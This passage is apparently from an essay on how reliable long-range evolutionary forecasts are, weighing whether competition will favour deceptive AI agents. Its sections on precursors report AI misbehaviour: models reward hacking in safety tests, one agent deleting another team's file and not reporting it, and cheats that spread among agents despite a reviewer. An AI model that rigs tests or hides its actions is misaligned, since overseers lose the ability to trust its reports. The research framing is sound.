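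The forecast of direction has held up better than any forecast of amount. Since 2000 the Amish have nearly doubled their share of the combined population of the United States and Canada, and they could keep gaining share for a long time even if their growth slowed a lot. It is less clear whether they would still be recognizably Amish after 300 years of expansion, since the profile lists affordable farmland and rural isolation among the reasons they start new settlements, and both would become scarce.

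### Twenty-five-year forecasts in politics

The best record of scored forecasts about human affairs comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) revisited questions that Tetlock had put to 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters estimated the probability that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that particular borders would change or that a region would break away.

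The researchers scored each answer by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On nuclear weapons, experts averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. Giving every country the overall frequency of change would have scored about 0.08, worse than either group, even though nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that frequency.

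When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they were not simply predicting more often that countries would go nuclear. But on borders and breakaway regions, experts scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference too small to mean anything. Error also grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast on border questions as on nuclear ones. Expertise helped with nuclear questions but not border questions, and nobody could have been sure of that in advance.

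Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as experts on nuclear weapons. Just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, openly became nuclear powers in the period, so the experts' advantage depends largely on how they rated a handful of countries. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid. They call their evidence wobbly and offer it as proof that some skill at forecasting 25 years ahead is possible.

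Their questions about nuclear war show how much a good record can depend on luck. In 1997, the experts gave an average chance of 11% that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the others, even though they would have known the same things when they made their forecasts. Both groups gave a chance of about 40% for the next 100 years, and nobody can score that answer until 2097.

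The study also found that forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years mostly raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. A 1% chance every year adds up to a 63% chance over a century, if the years are independent. An assessor forecasting selection could easily make the same mistake with lock-in. Even a 1% chance of lock-in per century makes lock-in practically certain over a million years.

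### Older forecasts and recent ones about AI

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a longer record in old predictions on behalf of the grant-making foundation then called Open Philanthropy, and found it hard to learn much from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, it's impossible to say whether a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 came true. Even when a forecast is precise, the data needed to check it may not exist. Most forecasters didn't say how confident they were, and few had any reason to expect that anyone would check.

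Muehlhauser also points out that researchers usually have nothing to compare old forecasts with, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend, so it is hard to tell whether a correct forecast took any skill. The forecasts he lists as precise enough to judge include one from 1972 that put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000 and one from 1980 that put world population at 6.35 billion. Both were only about 3% too high. But most of the carbon dioxide was already in the air in 1972, and most of the people were already alive in 1980, so even a forecaster with little skill could hardly have missed by much.

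Hanson's forecast of space settlement fails some of these tests and passes others. The 1998 version gives no date, but in 2008 Hanson gave a probability for his assumptions, which most earlier forecasters did not do. No one alive today will be able to check the forecast against the outcome.

Recent AI forecasts can be checked sooner because so much has happened so quickly. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

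Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given a 7% chance of that happening by the end of 2027.

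Nearly all these forecasters correctly expected AI to improve, but they were wrong about how fast it would improve and when something new would happen. They didn't underestimate everything, since they were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd blames one of his own errors on misreading exponential growth. On an exponential trend, a score that goes from 2% to 4% has made as much progress as one that goes from 10% to 20%. A type favored by selection also grows exponentially while it is rare. When it has grown from a millionth of the population to a thousandth, it has covered about half the distance to dominance, but most observers would see nothing happening.

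Todd's comparison covers one trend over a short time, and his own forecasts are among those he scores. The misses are also related, because a forecaster who misjudged the pace of AI would get many questions wrong at once. It would therefore be rash to conclude that forecasters generally expect too little change. The Amish example shows the opposite error of trusting an exponential trend for too long.

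AI may improve the record. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still have to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. One kind is the conditional question, which asks how one event would change the chance of another. Anyone who wants to act on a selection forecast needs to answer a conditional question, because they need to know how acting now would change the future.

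### How much of the record carries over

No scored record of forecasts about human societies reaches even a century ahead. Lenski's bacteria have already lived through more than the roughly 33,000 generations that star colonists would live through in a million years, at the 30 years per generation used earlier. But Lenski's group could predict later fitness because they had thousands of generations of data from the same flasks, and forecasters of star colonies have no such data.

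Selection forecasts usually make three kinds of claim, and claims about direction have the best record. Biologists can predict that a germ will evolve resistance to a drug, that bacteria will keep adapting to a constant environment, and that a group with large families and children who stay in it will grow as a share of the population. "The leading edge will fill with fast settlers" is also a claim about direction. A defender of such forecasts can reasonably say that most of the failures critics cite involve other kinds of claim, such as dates.

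The defender's argument is limited because, in each of these successes, somebody had already observed which way selection was pushing. Nobody has observed that for star colonies, and Papagiannis and Hanson disagree about the direction. The beetle experiment supports Hanson's claim about the edge, but it isn't evidence about who will hold the regions behind it. Some correct claims about direction are also too easy to count for much, just as nobody deserves credit for predicting that AI would improve.

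Forecasts of dates and amounts have done much worse. Flu forecasts hold up for about a year, the Amish forecast varies twentyfold with small changes in the rate, and AI forecasters with plenty of data missed by years or decades. Hanson and colleagues' dates for meeting a grabby civilization therefore deserve less trust than their claim that expanders spread.

Forecasts of novelties have the weakest record. Bostrom's unconscious workers and Hendrycks's selfish AI agents would both be new kinds of agent, and selection theory is more informative about what happens once such agents exist than about whether they will. The closest comparison is the citrate eaters, and the record before they appeared was compatible with almost any probability that they would. Hendrycks's forecast is easier to check than Bostrom's, because people are already building and copying AI agents, and researchers can check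 whether the selfish ones are spreading.

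## Finding near-term observations that bear on the forecast

Defenders can respond to criticism of these forecasts' record by pointing out that a first check needn't take a million years. If selection will shape the far future, it may already have observable effects. A near-term precursor is something observable now or within a few years that should look different depending on whether the forecast is right. Star colonies don't exist yet, so the search for precursors has to start with AI agents.

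These agents bear most directly on Hendrycks's forecast, extended over thousands of years, that competition will favor AI systems that cheat or deceive people when doing so gives them an advantage. The main rival view, the domestication reply, is that people will keep choosing which systems get copied. A good precursor should therefore be much more likely under one view than the other.

### How much an observation should count

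An observation supports the forecast only if it is more likely when the forecast is right than when it is wrong, which means its likelihood ratio is above 1. Someone who starts out 30% confident in the forecast has odds of 3 to 7. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises those odds to 9 to 7, or 56%, while a ratio of 1.2 raises them only to 3.6 to 7, or 34%.

Suppose someone thinks a forecast has a 30% chance of being right. They also think there is a 60% chance of seeing cheating agents win customers over the next year if it is right, and a 20% chance if it is wrong. Seeing this should raise their confidence in the forecast to 56%. Not seeing it should lower their confidence to 18%, because that outcome is half as likely if the forecast is right (40%) as if it is wrong (80%). Writing down both probabilities in advance makes it harder to count evidence for the forecast and ignore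 evidence against it.

But these figures overstate how much the observation supports a forecast about the far future, because a trend in this decade's market may not last. Suppose there is a 70% chance that selection favors cheats in today's market if the far-future forecast is right, and a 40% chance if it is wrong. Suppose also that the chance of seeing cheats win customers is 60% if selection favors them today and 20% if it does not. The chance of seeing cheats win customers is then 48% if the far-future forecast is right (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) and 36% if it is wrong (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2). The ratio falls from 3 to 1.33, so the observation raises a person's confidence in the forecast from 30% to only 36%.

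Weak observations can add up. Ten of them, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise a probability of 30% to 73%, but only if they are independent, so ten news stories about the same safety test count as one observation.

### Variation among present models

Lewontin's first condition for selection is variation, and AI models vary a great deal in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that the testers repeated each variant five times.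 In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Faisal reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

This variation is almost no evidence for the forecast. Breeders need variation as much as blind selection does, so both views predict it and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Which models cheated is a little more informative. The seven that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. If they cheat less because of how those companies train them, people are already doing some of the selecting. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports that open models from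 Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. This points the other way, because anyone can download and copy an open model, so developers have the least control over the reproduction of these models.

Using these scores to forecast the far future assumes that they measure a lasting disposition, and that this disposition would also show up when much more is at stake. Cawley (2026) makes the second part of this assumption in the title, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. There is some support for it. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But the test scenarios are artificial, and agents may act differently in real jobs. A developer can also change a model's disposition in the next release, so a score from 2026 may be a poor guide to models from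 2030.

### Inheritance from one model to the next

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins, a harmless habit that passed between models. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the others did.

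OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, the reward scored answers that mentioned the creatures higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. The habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy personality. Developers also reuse some of a model's outputs as training examples, which can pass a quirk on to the next model. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but was more prone to mention them than GPT-5.4.

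This is real inheritance that nobody intended. But the company then retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data.

The goblins bear on the forecast only if we assume that harmful traits will get through in the same way, generation after generation, faster than people remove them. The goblins give some reason to believe this, since GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found their cause. The assumption could fail if developers get better at tracing such habits, and OpenAI says the investigation gave its researchers new tools for doing so. However, goblins are easy to spot. If a model learned to hide its cheating, employees wouldn't see it in their chats, so removing goblins is only weak evidence that developers would catch it. A much better precursor would be a harmful habit that survives several generations of determined attempts to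 remove it.

### Whether users and markets favor such traits

Differential success is the most important condition here, because the two views disagree mainly about which systems people will keep and copy, and whether people will be free to choose.

The clearest recent case of users trying to keep a model is the protest over GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default since May 2024. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed access for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the nine days around the change. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, while about 13% concerned its usefulness for work.

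A model's ability to make people fond of it is therefore a form of fitness, because those people can help keep it running. OpenAI viewed this trait less favorably. According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and later presented reduced emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice, 190 days after first removing it.

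The protest and the retirement shift the forecast in opposite directions. Someone might give the restoration a likelihood ratio of 1.5, since it showed that users can override a developer, and the retirement a ratio of 0.7, since the override didn't last. The product is 1.05, which would barely change the forecast.

Treating this case as a precursor assumes that users' attachments will decide which systems last, even when developers object. Here the developer kept the power to switch the model off. Selection pressures could change if people became attached to open models that no company can withdraw. The evidence about users is also thin. Lai notes that the posts studied came from only 381 accounts, and although Wu collected 61,846 posts over eight months, all of them used the protest's hashtag, so neither study can show what most users wanted. Users who defended GPT-4o for its warmth may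 also not tolerate an agent that deceives them or deletes their files.

There are signs that developers select against bad behavior. OpenAI reports that its models' scores on a set of beneficial traits rose substantially between o3, from April 2025, and GPT-5.5 Thinking, from April 2026. This result is only slightly more likely if the domestication view is right than if the forecast is. OpenAI tested its own models on traits it had chosen, and one year in which competition left it room to improve them is weak evidence about a century of harder competition.

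User complaints are less informative than they look. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving, of which a language model classified 217 as reward hacking and 121 as severe. People will file more reports as they use more agents, whichever view is right, and a complaint doesn't show whether the customer then switched to another product.

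Researchers could run a better test by recording how often models of similar price and ability cheat, then seeing which of them gain users over the following year. Trackers like Gray Swan's would supply the cheating rates, and companies that sell access to many models may have the user numbers.

### Experiments with populations of agents

Researchers can also set up the competition themselves. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created markets of 20 agents, all running on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, with products of five-digit numbers, and earned 100 units for submitting any answer.

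In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token, a small piece of text. Each agent started with 1,000 units. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. No agent knew the payment rules or received any feedback, so none could have planned to exploit the market.

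Accuracy started at 37% in both markets. It rose to 94% in the market where errors were expensive, but fell to 10% in the one where tokens were expensive, because an agent that shows its working uses more tokens. An agent that used 309 tokens, the first-round average, lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth. At the final average of 160 tokens, it would last 17 rounds. Some surviving prompts included the instruction to be "a silent calculator". In 8 of the 10 runs of the market with expensive tokens, all the agents in the final round descended from a single founder.

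The fall in accuracy matters because the market did not reward it. Selection for one trait can also change a correlated trait, and forecasters who list only what a market rewards will miss this. Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits whose connection they already understood, but with real AI systems, nobody may know which traits are connected until competition has changed both.

They also ran a control with no market, removing two agents at random each round. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that rise might have been luck, but the rewording may also have made prompts more careful. If so, perhaps half of the improvement in the first market came from transmission rather than selection. Anyone who sees a trait spreading among real AI systems also has to separate transmission from selection, but without a control group.

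*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had no such control. In its experiment, 12 agents played a game in which one agent gives up some of its resources and its partner receives twice that amount. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and groups running on GPT-4o became less so. But only three of the five Claude groups succeeded. Those three began with average donations of 50% to 54%, while the two that failed began at 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes also say they could not rule out that new Claude agents simply leaned toward generosity when they rewrote the strategies.

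*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports that which strategy won depended on how long the players expected to deal with each other. The 24 agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Ten of the twelve strategies were classic rules, such as copying the opponent's last move, and the other two were models from Google and OpenAI. After each phase, the highest-scoring strategies got more copies.

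When each match had a 10% chance of ending after every move, OpenAI's newer model grew from 2 copies to 3 and Google's stayed at 2. With a 25% chance, no strategy in the tournament with the newer models gained or lost a copy in five phases. With a 75% chance, the Google model cooperated on 2.2% of its moves and grew from 2 copies to 16, while the OpenAI model cooperated on 95.7% and died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each setting only once and squared the agents' relative scores to speed up selection, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

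These three experiments support the claim that selection operates among language-model agents, but they give much less support to the claim that it favors cheats. Applying the results to the far future requires assuming that competition then will resemble one of the test environments, whose rules the researchers wrote themselves. Selection produced accurate, useless, generous and treacherous agents, depending on the rules and sometimes on luck. Believers in domestication can accept all of this, so the ratio is again close to 1.

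Experiments bear more directly on the dispute when someone tries to eliminate a behavior. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule against rigging the code. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the problem. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents could see in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

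Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which acted much like a breeder and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw one of those cheats then cheated themselves. On the domestication view, rejecting a behavior should suppress it, so this result warrants a ratio above 1, perhaps 1.5. It suggests that agents copy rejected methods as well as successful ones, which makes human control harder.

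Other results in the same paper count against a lasting spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts. When the conversation continued to a new problem, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that hadn't seen one. But when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% otherwise. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, and then none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next. Honest agents could also stop the spread, at least before the system had accepted the cheat. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, and with two warnings only 2 did.

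This would be a precursor of far-future selection only if cheating accumulated from one job to the next, and here it mostly disappeared. Cheating might accumulate in companies that keep a permanent shared memory or train new models on accepted work, which Vaid calls an important open problem.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

The observations so far barely change a reasonable person's confidence in the forecast. Whether to wait for stronger ones depends on what would be lost by waiting. Suppose, with invented units, that a hard-to-reverse treaty banning a whole class of self-copying systems gains 7 if the forecast is right and loses 3 if it is wrong. For a person who gives the forecast a 35% chance of being right, acting now is worth 0.35 × 7 − 0.65 × 3 = 0.5. The break-even probability is 30%.

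Now suppose a test will report in ten years and is right 80% of the time, whichever view is true. The person waits and acts only if the result favors the forecast. There is a 28% chance that the forecast is right and the test confirms it (0.35 × 0.8), and a 13% chance that it is wrong and the test supports it anyway (0.65 × 0.2). If f is the share of the gain that survives the delay, waiting is worth

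0.28 × 7f − 0.13 × 3 = 1.96f − 0.39

Waiting is worth more than acting now, which is worth 0.5, only if f, the share of the gain that survives the wait, is more than about 45%. If all of the gain survives, waiting is worth 1.57, about three times as much as acting now. If only a third survives, waiting is worth 0.26, and the person should act now.

The quality of the test matters as well:

| Test the person waits for | Value of waiting if nothing is lost | Share of the gain that must survive |
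|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 1.57 | 45% |
| Right 75% of the time | 1.35 | 54% |
| Settles for certain whether selection favors cheats today | 0.94 | 75% |
| Right 55% of the time | 0.50 | Waiting is never better |

The third row uses the earlier figures of 70% and 40% for the connection between today's market and the far future. Even knowing the present perfectly would be a mediocre test, because the later pressures would still be unknown. A test that is right 55% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. An unfavorable result would lower the person's probability only to 30.6%, which is just above break-even. They would act anyway, so they have no reason to wait for the result.

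Nobody has a test that is right 80% of the time, so the 45% threshold is optimistic. The share of the gain that would survive a ten-year delay varies between forecasts. For star settlement, Hanson argues that coordination has to come before colonists scatter, but nobody is close to launching, so waiting would probably lose little of it. For AI systems the loss could be much larger, because ten years is a long time in AI and Hendrycks warns that people who depend on a system may no longer be able to select against it. Someone who thinks that only a third of the gain would survive has a good reason to act on weak evidence, provided that 35% is a fair estimate. If the estimate should instead be a range that includes 30%, the calculation doesn't even show whether acting now is better than doing nothing.

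The case for waiting is weaker when people can undo the act. Suppose the person could act now and cancel the act, at a total loss of 1, if the 80% test later came out against the forecast. Acting now would be worth 0.98, and waiting would be better only if more than about 70% of the gain remained after the delay. A licensing rule with an expiry date may therefore be worth adopting while the evidence is too weak to justify a permanent ban.

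## Giving the forecast a weight

The treaty calculation assumed a 35% chance that the forecast is right and a gain of 7 units if it is. In practice, both numbers would be estimates, and estimates about the far future are very noisy. A decision-maker willing to use a single probability therefore has to decide how much to trust each estimate and how much of an act's effect would last long enough to matter.

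### Shrinkage

Suppose someone scores 150 on an IQ test, where the average is 100. The best guess for their score on a second test is below 150, because luck probably helped the first time. Statisticians use the term shrinkage for moving a noisy estimate toward what they believed beforehand, and they move it further when the estimate is noisier.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied this idea to donations in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011). He argued against ranking charities by rough calculations of how much good each dollar would do. Ranking this way is like preferring a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

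Suppose a person's beliefs beforehand follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If they then get an estimate X whose error has a standard deviation of e, the adjusted estimate is

X / (1 + e²)

An estimate of 10 counts as 5 if its error is 1, and as about 0.1 if its error is 10. Far-future estimates are usually closer to the second case, because their errors are often as large as the estimates. If the error always equals the estimate, the formula becomes X / (1 + X²), which falls as X grows beyond 1. An estimate of 100 then counts as 0.01, and an estimate of 1,000 as 0.001. An advocate who claims higher stakes without better evidence therefore weakens the case.

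A flat discount doesn't have this effect. Someone who assumes a 99.99% chance that a calculation is worthless still multiplies its result by 0.0001, so a large enough result will always outweigh the alternatives.

An assessor can also shrink the inputs to a forecast. Suppose the advantages of comparable traits typically lie within 0.1 percentage points of zero, and a forecaster estimates an advantage of 1% per generation, with an error of 0.5 points. The adjusted advantage is about 0.04%. A type that starts at one in a million would then take about 36,000 generations to reach half the population, rather than 1,400.

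Probabilities need a different scale, because they can't go below 0 or above 1. One option is to average the logarithms of the odds. Suppose a reader gave a forecast a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) before reading a writer who gives it 80% (4 to 1). If the reader trusts both judgments equally, the combined odds are 2 to 3, or 40%. If the reader gives the writer's view only a tenth of the weight, the result is about 14%. Since the treaty is worth supporting only if the probability is at least 30%, the reader would support it in the first case but not in the second.

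Karnofsky puts much more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. With a normal prior that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a single estimate of 10 with a standard error of 10 is adjusted down to about 0.1. The average of ten such independent estimates has an error of only 3.2, so it is adjusted to about 0.9. Estimates that share an assumption add less.

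People who compare many forecasts and act on the most striking one also face the optimizer's curse, because that forecast is likely to have a large error. If the true value of something is 0 and ten independent estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest will average about 1.5. One proposed remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate toward a starting belief, or prior. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) criticizes this remedy, which works only as well as the prior somebody chooses.

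### The choice of prior

Karnofsky conceded that a prior is hard to justify. His example was BeerAdvocate, a website that rated each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score. The site gave no formal reason for choosing ten, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings had changed dramatically when it lowered the number. A prior for attempts to influence star colonies is even harder to justify because, unlike the average beer score, their average value is unknown.

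The main criticism is that a bell curve is far too confident. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* points out that its probability density ten standard deviations from the center is about 10^22 times lower than at the center. To show how extreme this is, the paper uses the example of a magic coin that always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that we can save, and is otherwise fair. It would take about 72 heads in a row to cancel a factor of 10^22, and most people would be convinced long before that.

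Charities may differ in effectiveness by factors of ten or a hundred. If so, a bell curve fits the logarithm of their value better than the value itself, and rare, enormous successes raise the average above the median. The average is 1.65 times the median if the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, and 90 times the median if the standard deviation is 3. A forecaster may already have lowered an estimate that looked too good to be true, so discounting it again risks counting the same doubt twice.

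Shrinkage can also occur without a bell curve. The same critique describes a project with a 50% chance of being worth 1, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100, and no value otherwise. A study of the project reports the true value half the time and otherwise reports one of the three values at random. A report of 100 is four times as likely if the project is worth 100 as if it isn't, but it raises the project's expected value only from 0.51 to 0.54, because a value of 100 was so improbable to begin with.

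Karnofsky replied that he largely agreed with the title. He thinks a huge possible payoff neither rules out a project nor shows that it is a good one, and that shrinkage rules out only projects with no strong argument that they would work. He also thinks people can rarely do the adjustment formally, and prefers to say openly when he is relying on intuition. Relying on intuition is reasonable for a donor who has seen many charities, but nobody has ever had feedback on intuitions about star colonies.

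### Tarsney's model of fading effects

Tarsney takes a different approach to unreliable long-run estimates by modeling one specific reason why an act's effects might shrink with time. The model covers attempts to move the world into a better state that will then last. The value of such an attempt depends on four factors:

- Importance is how much better the new state is than the alternative.
- Tractability is how much the act raises the chance of reaching it.
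- Persistence is how long the new state would last.
- Complement persistence is how long the world would have stayed in the worse state without the act.

People easily overlook complement persistence, which is how long the alternative would have lasted without the intervention. If a reform would have happened ten years later anyway, bringing it about now gains only ten years of its benefits.

A nullifying event is one after which it no longer matters whether an earlier act succeeded. Suppose a program saves humanity from a pandemic. If a war wipes out humanity 50,000 years later, the program has no further effect. The same is true if aliens arrive who would have settled Earth's neighborhood had humanity died out.

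Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programs in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life, or one unit of value. Research on pandemic risks would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. The value of the research is

EV = p × ∫ [v_E + v_S N(t)] e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, v_E is the yearly value of life on Earth, v_S is the yearly value of life around each settled star, and N(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. The yearly rate of nullifying events is r, so e^(−rt) is the chance that none has happened by time t. The integral starts a thousand years from now and runs until the stars burn out, about 100 trillion years later.

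To estimate p, Tarsney supposes that if humanity spent a thousand years working only on its survival, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. Five billion people would work about 10^16 hours in that time, and $1 million buys 20,000 hours. If every hour helps equally, p is 2 in 100 trillion. Tarsney also assumes that Earth keeps producing 6 billion years of healthy life annually, that each settled star adds 300 million, and that settlement spreads at a tenth of light speed. A second version of the model leaves out space settlement.

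| Rate of nullifying events | Chance that the effect survives 10,000 years | Value of the research if humanity settles the stars | Value if it stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 years | 0.005% | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| One per 10,000 years | 37% | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| One per 100,000 years | 90% | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| One per million years | 99% | 47 million | 0.01 |

Public health is worth 1 on this scale. With settlement, the research is better if nullifying events happen less often than about once in 7,400 years (0.000135 times a year). Without settlement, they must happen less often than about once in 83 million years (0.000000012 times a year).

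The event rate matters so much because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. If events are ten times rarer, settlers have ten times as long to expand, so they reach a thousand times as many stars and hold them for ten times as long. The value therefore rises about 10,000-fold over much of the range. For the same reason, if p were 10,000 times larger, the threshold rate would rise only tenfold.

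Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that fading starts only after the first thousand years, even though many skeptics doubt that people can predict their influence even ten years ahead. Strictly, p already allows for anything that undoes the act within that time, but they are right that putting all of this into p hides much of the dispute. Tarsney bases the estimate of p on how much work $1 million buys, which does not show that anyone knows how to direct the work. A badly chosen program could make p negative.

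### When selection erases earlier efforts

Tarsney suspects that reducing the risk of extinction may do more good than changing values or institutions, because people can more easily undo such changes or make them later without our help. Selection could also undo these changes or bring them about later.

Suppose a movement makes kind settlers more common, but selection gives them a 1% disadvantage per generation. The ratio of kind settlers to others shrinks by a factor of 1.01 each generation. If a generation lasts 30 years, only 3.6% of the movement's effect on that ratio remains after 10,000 years. The effect would fade at the same rate if a nullifying event happened every 3,000 years on average. With a disadvantage of 0.01%, 97% of the effect remains.

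If selection favors the kind settlers, the movement's effect is also temporary, because those settlers would have taken over anyway. With a 1% advantage, doubling their initial numbers brings the takeover forward by about 70 generations, or 2,100 years.

Together, these cases count against using the forecast as a reason to shape values now. If selection is strong, it erases most early attempts, so the forecast supports only acts that change whether or how selection operates, such as agreeing on rules before colonists scatter. If selection is weak, early choices may last, but the forecast gives less reason to make them because selection would change little anyway.

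If x is the share of an early effect that survives until some later date, selection removes 1 − x, which can serve as a measure of how much damage there is to prevent. The product x(1 − x) is then a crude measure of how much reason the forecast gives for shaping values early. It peaks at 0.25, when selection has erased half of the effect, and is about 0.00005 when the selection coefficient times the number of generations is 10.

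But the argument has exceptions, because selection may be strong on one trait and absent on another. For example, patient settlers may outcompete impatient ones, while their ultimate aims make no difference to how well they compete. Someone who wants kindness to survive could then try to spread it among the people most likely to compete well, and the forecast would help identify them.

Lock-in could also preserve an early effect before selection erases it. While a type is rare, the expected share of the effect that survives until lock-in is about λ / (λ + s), where λ is the chance of lock-in per generation and s is the type's disadvantage. If s is 1% and λ is 0.1%, about 9% survives. If λ is also 1%, about half survives. Early work on values can therefore still matter under strong selection if people expect lock-in soon, as they might if they think AI systems will soon be able to preserve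 their goals.

The argument also overvalues acts that change how selection operates, because their effects can fade too. Suppose a government stops selection among colonies, and such governments collapse about once every 1,000 years. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 0.005%, and selection resumes when it falls. Creating the government only delays the forecast outcome unless someone can make it last or rebuild it. People may also not know which act would work, which Thorstad calls option unawareness.

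If selection is weak, the forecast adds little to the other reasons people have for promoting good values, but those reasons still hold. A parent doesn't need a forecast of the far future to have a reason to teach a child to be kind.

The forecast also affects the value of humanity's survival. Tarsney worries that a spacefaring civilization might last while its good qualities do not. A 50% chance that selection leaves a future with nothing of value would halve the value of the pandemic research, but would lower the threshold event rate only from 0.000135 to about 0.00011 a year. If the bad future would instead be as bad as the good one would be good, a 50% chance of it cancels the value, and a 60% chance makes preventing extinction harmful in expectation. The sum can become negative without the exact balance between good and bad that Tarsney considers an improbable coincidence, so people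 who accept the forecast have to decide how bad that future would be.

### Tiny probabilities of huge payoffs

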